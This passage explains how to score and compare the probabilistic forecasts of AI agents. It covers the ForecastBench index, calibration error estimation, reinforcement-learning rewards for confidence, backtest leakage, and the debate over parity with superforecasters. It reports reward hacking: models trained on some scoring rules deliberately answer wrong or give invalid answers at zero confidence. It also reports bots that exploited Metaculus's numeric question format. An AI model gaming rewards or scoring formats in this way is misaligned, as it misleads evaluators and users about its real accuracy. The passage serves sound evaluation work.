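Perfect foresight scores 100%, saying 50% to everything scores 50%, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0%. Agent A would get 50% and Agent B 58.8%. The index is easy to mistake for the percentage of correct answers. In an example from Kučinskas and colleagues, a forecaster says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't. This forecaster is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of 51%.

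After two readers objected, the institute withdrew its claim that the index is strictly proper. On a single question, the square root turns squared error into absolute error, which rewards false certainty. With many questions, the problem nearly disappears. In the institute's example of ten independent events, each with a 70% chance, the forecast with the best expected index is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench also averages the Brier scores before taking the root, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. Anyone who uses the index should do the same, because averaging an index computed for each question amounts to ranking by absolute error.

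The root also stretches the top of the scale, so that the same improvement in Brier score is worth more index points to a good forecaster than to a poor one. When the institute switched, its straight-line projection of when models would match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, although no forecast had changed. (By July 2026 it was reporting that they had probably done so already.)

Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50% on the index as an uninformed guess. That is right for a forecaster who knows nothing, but one who knows that only 10% of the events on a list will happen, and forecasts 10% for each, gets a Brier score of 0.09 and an unadjusted index of 70%.

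ForecastBench combines the two methods. It averages a forecaster's adjusted scores, adds back a constant for the average difficulty of the questions, and converts the result to an index. The constant changes as more questions resolve, so indexes from different months aren't directly comparable. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions had stayed at −0.0173 since 2024, while their published index fell from 80.3% to 75.6% between April and August 2026.

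The forecasters also see a market price in the prompt. Dominus calculates that a forecaster that submitted this price unchanged would have had an index of about 71% on market questions in August, so 71% is a more sensible zero point than 50%.

Other leaderboards score forecasters relative to each other. A peer score is the difference between a forecaster's score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting platform Metaculus also ranks models by a skill score that sets GPT-4o's level at zero. Relative scores adjust well for differences in question difficulty, provided the rivals are about equally good from one question to the next. They don't measure absolute quality. A mediocre agent can score well against weak rivals, and its peer score falls when better ones join.

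Awarding prizes by rank can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few places, which encouraged people to distort their probabilities. Suppose 20 forecasters all correctly believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the best score on this one question wins. If they all report 70%, they tie. If one reports 75% while the others still report 70%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens. This raises its chance of winning to 70% but worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0025. A developer who enters many versions of an agent and advertises the best one benefits from extreme forecasts in the same way.

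### Telling a model the rule

Proper scoring rules come from work with people, whom an experimenter can pay according to their score, but a language model has no obvious stake in the result. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether announcing the rule to a model makes any difference. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition such as diabetes, with or without telling them that squared error would decide the score. The test covered four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

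GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its answers by 7 points (root mean square) when it saw the warning. But its answers to the same prompt already varied with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the change was within its usual variation. The same was true of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and of DeepSeek R1. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed by 22 points, compared with a standard deviation of 10. These figures don't show whether the answers became more accurate, and a model already giving its best estimates would have no reason to change them. Telling models that they will be scored by absolute error would be a better test, since a model that responds to incentives should then answer 0% or 100%. Yamin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, but the comparison they report is for squared error.

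*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions instead. For example, the model is told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. In general, the penalty for a threshold t is t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The paper argues that if the threshold isn't stated, a model that answers rarely and one that answers often can each score higher, depending on the undisclosed penalty.

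### Training a model on the rule

Training gives a model a stake in the score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and the training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually reward only correct answers, which gives the model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence p with its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

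reward = y − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports q as its confidence, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, it got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right, with an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.21. Most of that improvement came from removing overconfidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and gave every answer 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, so distinguishing right answers from wrong ones accounts for only about 0.025 of the 0.16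 improvement. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, but a separate classifier trained to judge the answers of the model with the ordinary reward reached 0.66.

Training improved calibration far more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09, even when they told it to skip the analysis.

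Some proper scoring rules are unsafe as rewards. Propriety assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, but a model that chooses its own answer can affect whether that answer is right. If the reward is based on the Brier score alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported with 60% confidence, receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence receives none. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive to answer wrongly under the Brier rule but not under the logarithmic rule. With the logarithmic rule and the added point, the 60% answer scores −0.07 on average and the deliberately wrong answer scores 0, which is the better score whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

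Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game in which the model predicts the next draw from five options and may give an invalid answer. After training with the log reward, the model gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. Its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00, but its accuracy was zero. The log reward did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

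Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the same sabotage on ordinary question sets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
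| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty rewards a model for deliberately answering wrong when its chance of being right is below 50%, and the model did lose the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Calibration scores alone would not have shown this problem, so every report of a calibration score should also include accuracy. A model that forecasts elections or interest rates can't use this strategy because it can't control the outcome.

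The choice of rule affects the result even among rules that reward both honesty and effort. Tan and colleagues built several such rules that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Reporting honest confidence is still optimal under all of them, but models trained with rules that penalised overconfidence less tended to end up more overconfident. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper rules as rewards for forecasting real events. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. The differences in overall accuracy were smaller. The same ideal forecaster would score best under every proper rule, but training stops short of that ideal, and each rule weights the remaining errors differently.

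A model trained on a scoring rule therefore has an advantage when it is evaluated with the same rule, so it is useful to check the result with a second proper rule. Evaluating the model on new kinds of task is a harder test. On six question sets outside its training, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier penalty had an average ECE of 0.21. This was seven times its ECE on HotpotQA, but less than half that of the model trained only to be correct.

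## Estimating calibration from limited data

The breakdown of Agent B's Brier score treated its success rates of 80% and 20% as exact. Each rate came from 50 tasks, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different rate. Real agent tests are often this size or a few times larger, so the examiner has to work out how much of a measured calibration error is due to the agent and how much to chance.

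### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probability the forecaster gave them. To draw one, the examiner sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one point for each bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis.

A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal on a reliability diagram. If the forecasts are an agent's estimates of its own success, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. For forecasts of outside events, points above the diagonal can also mean overconfidence at the low end. If events given a 10% chance happen 25% of the time, the forecaster was too sure that they wouldn't happen. A curve flatter than the diagonal means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a horizontal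 one means no discrimination. A bar chart of the number of forecasts in each bin helps, since a point based on three forecasts means little.

ECE is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p_b − y_b|

Here n is the total number of forecasts, n_b is the number in bin b, p_b is their average stated probability and y_b is the share of those events that happened. The table gives a worked example with 200 invented forecasts.

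| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 15% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 20 | 3 | 15% | 10 |
| 35% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 5 |
| 45% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 10 |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 |
| 65% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 10 |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 |
| 85% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 5 |

The gaps average 7 points, so the ECE is 0.07. This is also a typical result for a forecaster that is perfectly calibrated.

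### Why luck looks like miscalibration

If m independent events each have probability p, the share that happens has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). For 20 events at 55%, this is 11 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between forecast and observed frequencies, so a bin that comes out too high doesn't cancel one that comes out too low. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is 9 points for the 55% bin and 4 points for the 95% bin. Averaged over ten bins of 20 forecasts, this gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 forecasts instead of 200, the gaps shrink by a factor of √10, and the ECE due to luck alone falls to about 0.02.

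For forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster is roughly 0.32 × √(bins/forecasts). With 200 forecasts, that is 0.05 for five bins and 0.10 for twenty. Merging neighbouring rows of the table in pairs lowers its ECE from 0.07 to 0.05 without changing any forecasts or outcomes.

Using very few bins can hide miscalibration, because opposite errors cancel. The agent in the first section that said 90% or 10%, but succeeded half the time either way, has an ECE of 0.40 with two bins and zero with one. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated the confidence scores of image classifiers and found that the best number of bins grows with sample size. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

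Reliability diagrams are just as sensitive to the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

The inflation is worst for agents that are nearly calibrated. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, measured ECE on random subsets of 771 test items. The average fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, because most of the error was real. An agent with a true error of 0.02 could look several times worse on a sample of 50. If two agents are equally calibrated, the one with fewer tasks will tend to have the higher ECE. An agent that uses the whole scale will also tend to have a higher ECE than an equally calibrated one that gives nearly every task the same number, because the second agent fills only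 one or two bins.

### Baselines and better estimators

The simplest remedy is to simulate a perfectly calibrated agent as a baseline. The examiner assumes that the agent's stated probabilities are exactly right and simulates outcomes from them, so an 80% forecast comes true with probability 80%. The examiner then calculates the ECE using the simulated outcomes and repeats the process about 1,000 times. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes a version called consistency resampling, which also resamples the forecasts.

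Agent B's ECE was 0.10. In simulations, a perfectly calibrated agent that made the same 50 forecasts of 90% and 50 of 30% would have an average ECE of 0.04 and would reach 0.10 only about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for B's error. The same simulations can be used to draw a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram, showing how far each point might stray by chance. With a 90% band and ten points, a calibrated agent would have about one point outside the band on average.

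A permutation baseline tests discrimination, which is whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The examiner shuffles the outcomes among the forecasts 1,000 times. Shuffling preserves the average confidence and the success rate but breaks any link between confidence and outcome, so the shuffled AUROCs centre on 0.5. If the agent's real AUROC isn't higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence of discrimination.

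Another approach is to subtract the part of the error that luck would be expected to add. For the squared gap in a bin of m forecasts, the corrected value is

(p_b − y_b)² − y_b(1 − y_b)/(m − 1).

In both of B's bins this is 0.01 − 0.16/49, or 0.0067, so the amount noise would add on average is about a third of B's reliability term. The absolute gap has no such simple formula, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) approximates the correction with a normal distribution. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero. It also recommends them for hypothesis tests, because tests with uncorrected estimates reject well-calibrated models too often.

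Other methods set the bins from the data. Roelofs and colleagues use as many equal-sized bins as they can while the observed frequency still rises with confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models. Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring groups whenever the frequency falls as confidence rises. In the table, it would merge the forecasts of 65% and 75% into one group at 70%. Smoothed ECE, which *ConfidenceBench* reports alongside the ten-bin version, averages over nearby forecasts instead of using bins.

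Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to part of the data and use the rest to estimate the calibration error. For each held-out forecast p with outcome y, they record y − p if the correction would raise the forecast and p − y if it would lower it. The average of these values is their estimate. If the agent is calibrated, outcomes match forecasts on average whether the correction raises or lowers them, so the estimate is zero apart from sampling noise.

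Berta and colleagues tested calibration estimators on the predictions of 176 classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measurement overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets, compared with 13% to 34% for estimators that used held-out data. Even so, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins was statistically tied with their default method in accuracy. The test sets had at least 915 cases, which is more than many agent tests have. They also prove that no estimator can be unbiased in all cases. For a typical agent test, equal-sized bins and a simulated baseline are probably enough.

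No estimator can make up for a very small sample. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, calibration errors had to exceed 10 percentage points to be reliably detectable with fewer than 500 forecasts, and detecting a 2-point error required more than 10,000. Average overconfidence is much easier to measure because it needs no bins. With 200 tasks, its standard error for a calibrated agent is at most 3.5 points. An examiner with 200 tasks can therefore detect average overconfidence of 10 points, but can't learn much about the shape of the calibration curve.

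### Intervals, and questions that share a cause

The Brier score is an average of per-task scores, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those scores divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for simple averages and reserves the bootstrap for more complicated measures, such as AUROC. To bootstrap, the examiner draws n tasks at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After 1,000 or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

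Bootstrap intervals work badly for ECE because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the sample. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose true ECE is zero, a sample of 200 forecasts in ten bins has an average ECE of 0.07, and its resamples average about 0.10. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that its bootstrap intervals for smoothed ECE may not contain the estimate. The interval can instead be built around a noise-corrected estimate, as *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) does for the squared version of ECE.

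These methods all assume the outcomes are independent. Many questions asked in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the presidential election. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster could treat one result as certain and then be right or wrong about many questions at once.

Another of its examples is a papal election with 100 candidates and a separate question about each. One forecaster gives every candidate a 1% chance and gets an ECE of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster has a lower Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) but an ECE of 0.01. That forecaster could not have looked calibrated in the 10% bin, because all 100 questions depend on a single event and the share of the five favourites who win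 can only be 0% or 20%.

The more strongly outcomes within a group are correlated, the more information is lost. If their correlation is ρ, a group of m questions is equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies this formula to repeated samples from a model. For example, 200 questions in 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, are equivalent to about 54 independent questions. Miller found a larger loss on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, as if the test had about 1,000 independent questions.

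The remedy is to resample whole groups, such as all the bugs from one software project. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) suggests comparing three schemes on coding benchmarks: resampling individual tasks, tasks within each project, and whole projects. If the results are similar, the grouping makes little difference.

Resampling can't add groups to the data. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) used 5,000 resamples grouped by original problem, but part of its analysis compared only three target models. Even if all three models show a difference in the same direction, a one-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 1/8. For forecasts of events, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using several separate periods with different forecasting dates, so that a single election affects only one of them.

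### How many questions are enough to separate two agents?

To compare two agents, an examiner should give them the same questions and average the difference between their scores on each one. This paired comparison can detect an agent that is always 1% closer to the outcome than the other. Separate intervals for the two scores would probably overlap, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, because they include all the variation between easy and hard questions.

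*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a rule for comparing two forecasters on independent yes-or-no events. If their probabilities typically differ by δ (root mean square), the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. A gap of twice that size is unlikely to be luck. With 100 questions and forecasts that typically differ by 10 percentage points, the gap has to exceed 0.02 to meet this standard.

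A test that barely meets this rule would still miss a real difference of that size about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula accounts for this. Combined with MacKay's bound, it gives N ≈ 8δ²/gap² for the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True gap in Brier score | Forecasts differ by 10 points | Forecasts differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 questions | 800 questions |
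| 0.01 | 800 questions | 3,200 questions |
| 0.005 | 3,200 questions | 12,800 questions |

Fewer questions are needed if most outcomes are close to certain, and more if the questions share causes. In the earlier example of 20 groups, the required numbers would be 3.7 times larger. MacKay won a football forecasting contest over 64 matches by 0.002 and concludes that he was probably lucky. Published rankings rarely include the smallest difference their data can detect, and according to *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), no leaderboard for time-series forecasting does.

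MacKay's rule doesn't apply to self-forecasts, because one agent may succeed at a task where the other fails. The examiner can still calculate a standard error from the standard deviation of the score differences. If A and B attempted the same 100 tasks, B's advantage of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.13. That is enough evidence to tell these two agents apart, but the difference between their scores is unusually large. Repeated runs help a little when tasks are scarce. In one of Miller's examples, running each task twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds.

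### Recalibration as a test

Recalibration converts an agent's stated probabilities into better ones by using its past results. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Changing b moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing a spreads them out or pulls them together. The examiner fits both numbers to one half of the tasks and applies them to the other half. Fitting and testing on the same tasks would partly correct for luck and make the result look too good. (Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% need clipping first, because their logits are infinite.)

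For Agent B, Platt scaling with a = 0.91 and b = −0.61 changes 90% forecasts to 80% and 30% forecasts to 20%. This removes its overconfidence but leaves its AUROC at 0.80, because the order of the forecasts stays the same. If an agent forecasts 90% on every task and succeeds on 60% of them, Platt scaling changes every forecast to 60%. This lowers the ECE from 0.30 to zero and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24, but the forecasts still don't distinguish the tasks it succeeds on from the tasks it fails.

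The improvement from recalibration on held-out tasks shows how much the agent lost by stating the wrong level of confidence. The examiner then compares the recalibrated score with the score from always forecasting the success rate. If the two are equal, the agent's confidence contains no usable information about individual tasks, and rescaling can't add any.

Platt scaling has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't correct every shape of error. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) found that the corrected curve typically kept some features of the original. Isotonic regression avoided this but produced jagged curves. Any correction also depends on the mix of tasks staying the same. If B moves to harder work and succeeds on 60% and 10% of its two groups, its corrected forecasts of 80% and 20% are overconfident again.

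### Averages that hide local overconfidence

Suppose a coding agent states 80% confidence on every task but succeeds on 95% of Python tasks and 65% of database tasks. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall success rate is 80%, the ECE is zero and recalibration changes nothing. But for a user who only has database tasks, the agent is overconfident by 15 points.

The examiner can analyse each kind of task separately, but the samples get smaller. If 200 forecasts are split evenly across five kinds of task, each has 40, and even a perfectly calibrated agent would have a ten-bin ECE of about 0.16 by chance. Average overconfidence is a better measure for samples this small, with a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. The examiner should also choose the categories in advance, because if they check twenty, at least one will probably look bad by chance.

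The Metacognitive Probe (Oliveira, May 2026) reports separate scores for this reason. Its five tasks cover matching confidence to correctness, judging outside claims, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, varying confidence across factual questions, and checking chains of reasoning. It was given to eight models and 69 people.

Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth of the eight models on the combined score, but its scores on two tasks differed widely. It had the highest score on the first, 88 out of 100, and its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.55 with correctness over 24 questions. It had the lowest score on the factual questions, 41. It stated 100% confidence in eleven of its twelve answers and 95% in the other, but the marking program counted four of the twelve as wrong. A system that sent answers to a human whenever confidence fell below 80% would have sent none of them.

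The 47-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The first score is based on a correlation and the second on the Brier score, minus up to 30 points if confidence varies too little, so they aren't on the same scale. Oliveira also set the thresholds for these deductions after seeing the models' results. Without the deductions, the published formula gives Flash 67 on the factual questions, although the paper reports 60.

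Two of the four answers marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected form, such as "Lord Ismay" for "Hastings Ismay". Counting them as correct raises the undeducted score to 83, close to the panel's highest score of 88, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved. Flash still assigned complete confidence to two wrong answers, but two errors in twelve are compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 48%. Flash's correlation on the first task is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.80, and Sonnet's correlation was almost the same, at 0.54.

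The human results don't support the Probe as a general measure of metacognition. Oliveira had set a standard for how closely participants' results should agree, and none of the five tasks met it in full. He had also predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.30 between education and scores, but it was −0.07, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.10. The sample was poorly suited to testing this, since 97% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

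## Testing forecasts of real events

Unlike the questions in the Metacognitive Probe, questions about future events have no known answers when the agent responds. This makes cheating hard, but the evaluator has to decide in advance exactly what will count as a yes and then wait for the results.

### Running a live test

A forecasting question needs a deadline and a source that will settle it. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI agents for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 and took the answer, $4.103, from official energy statistics. If it had asked whether gasoline would be expensive that spring, the answer would have depended on the evaluator's idea of "expensive". Even experienced writers produce some flawed questions, and Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 tournament. Evaluators should set the rule for annulling questions in advance, because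 it is tempting to call a question ambiguous after a favoured agent has got it wrong.

The examiner also has to decide what the agent may read. Giving a model only the question tests its memory and reasoning, while giving it web access also tests how well it searches. ForecastBench has a "baseline" leaderboard for models without tools and a "tournament" leaderboard that allows any method.

All forecasters should answer a question at about the same time, because later ones have more news. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew up their questions ten days before the deadline to leave time to survey people. They sent the questions to AI teams only 24 hours before the deadline, so that nobody could answer 1,000 of them by hand. Metaculus gives its professional forecasters three days for each question and AI agents, which it calls bots, the last 90 minutes of that period.

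Scoring has to allow for agents skipping some questions. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score instead of their average, which rewards answering more questions. In spring 2026, a bot that answered 51 of the 297 scored questions finished 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five. Some bots also exploited the format of Metaculus's numeric questions. On questions about a count, such as an aircraft maker's monthly deliveries, they put all their probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them. This raised their scores without improving their forecasts, and people entering forecasts on a screen could not easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of the questions where it found this.

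Forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. Each data-based question on ForecastBench covers up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Even short-term questions delay the results. The spring tournament stopped asking questions in mid-April, and its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), came out on 2 September. By the time the results of a live test are published, the models tested have usually been replaced.

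### Tests on past events

A backtest avoids the wait for outcomes by asking about events that have already happened. The events must come after the model's training data ends, and the agent may read only documents from before each event. The examiner can score the answers immediately, so developers can repeat the test after every change to an agent. Keeping outcomes from the agent is difficult because they can leak in several ways.

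The model may already have learned the outcome of an event in training. Karger and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge cutoff is usually an estimate based on its main training data, and that later rounds of training can add more recent facts. The outcome may also appear in search results, for instance when a website has updated an old article without changing its date.

The choice of questions can reveal answers too. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticises the Daily Oracle benchmark for generating questions from articles that report the outcome. News articles mostly report things that happened. If a question about a minister's resignation exists only because the minister resigned, an agent can do well by favouring yes.

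Another benchmark, Agentic Time Machine, filters the live web for its agents, but the filter uses the correct answer, so what an agent sees can depend on the outcome. If the filter removes pages that reveal the answer, and there are many more of these when an event happened than when it didn't, then unusually few search results are a clue that it happened. The paper's own benchmark uses questions written as of a chosen past date and filters pages without using the answers.

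Even a few leaked answers can greatly improve an agent's score. If an agent with a true Brier score of 0.12 finds the answer to one question in six and scores perfectly on those, its average falls to 0.10. That 0.02 improvement is larger than the best models' yearly improvement on ForecastBench, which Bastani and colleagues estimate at 0.016. Leaks also make an agent look better calibrated, because they add forecasts near 0% and 100% that are always right.

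The system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters, and its developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results leaked information. If leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 20 results per question would find at least one leak on 28% of questions. The real share is probably lower, since leaks tend to cluster, and many don't settle the question. But a lead of 0.003 is so small that modest leakage could account for it. The developers also note that backtests have a limit no filter can remove, because nobody can go back and collect the forecasts people would have made at the time. A comparison with people has to use questions that people answered before the outcome was known.

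Backtests are useful for choosing between two versions of an agent, as long as both have the same access to leaked information. Showing that an agent matches the best human forecasters requires a live test.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench runs a new round every two weeks, now with 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with public data. One from September 2025 was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley world record a month later, and another was whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

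A new model appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because the institute found that rankings based on fewer resolved questions were too unstable. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and appeared on 20 October. A preliminary leaderboard shows results on dataset questions after about ten days.

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, who spent nine days on the task in July 2024. Each began with 20 of the 200 questions. From about halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and an average of eight, and the benchmark uses the median. In that first comparison, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122, about the same as the median of 500 members of the public (0.121).

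By October 2025, after the switch to difficulty-adjusted scores, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The public had fallen to 22nd place. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute made the announcement early in that interval, in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from a company called Cassi, gathers news and then combines forecasts from several models. The institute found no significant difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). The same was true of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters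 on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgment because they often concern one-off events.

Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and failing to find a difference in such a small sample is weak evidence of equality. Dominus puts Cassi's lead over the market on such questions at 0.022 and the superforecasters' at 0.017, each with a 95% interval about 0.035 wide. The difference of 0.005 between these leads has a margin of error of about 0.024. Cassi could be well ahead, or the superforecasters could still be ahead by about 0.02, the size of the overall gap in October 2025.

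### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied within weeks. Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024. It also says the 2024 participants worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas in practice superforecasters work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. "Largely alone" is an exaggeration, given the group stage. The participants did update very little, but the AI systems don't revise their submitted forecasts either. A contest with continuous updating would be closer to how people use forecasts, and might favour either side.

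One reader of Bastani and colleagues' October results made the opposite complaint. The benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of people, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. This objection applies less to Cassi, which itself combines several models.

Earlier in the year, while the superforecasters still led, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised another problem. In it, a superforecaster notes that many AI systems enter each round and that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems were each worse than the superforecasters by one standard error, and their luck were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one appeared to be ahead. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the July results as a whole, because systems from three separate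 companies came close and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. But these entries answered many of the same questions, so an unusually favourable set could have helped them all.

Good Judgment also objects that too many questions can be answered from data. Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up numbers and calculating how often something has happened before, which suits a language model with tools. Some market questions are similar, and Good Judgment gives the examples of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. *AIA Forecaster* makes a related complaint about relevance, citing questions on chess ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in the Metaculus tournaments. These objections limit how far the result applies but don't make it wrong, since forecasting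 from records is still forecasting. A foreign ministry, for example, should want to see scores on political questions alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute had conceded some of this in its announcement. It warned that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and it described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also promised new dataset questions and a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment answered that the results of another single round would become less reliable over time too. Regular rounds would mostly answer that objection, but superforecasters are expensive.

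### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's tournament prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Prediction markets are accurate, so a model can score well by repeating the price. GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

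ForecastBench's original scoring encouraged this by rewarding agreement with the market. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored each forecast by its distance from the latest market price.

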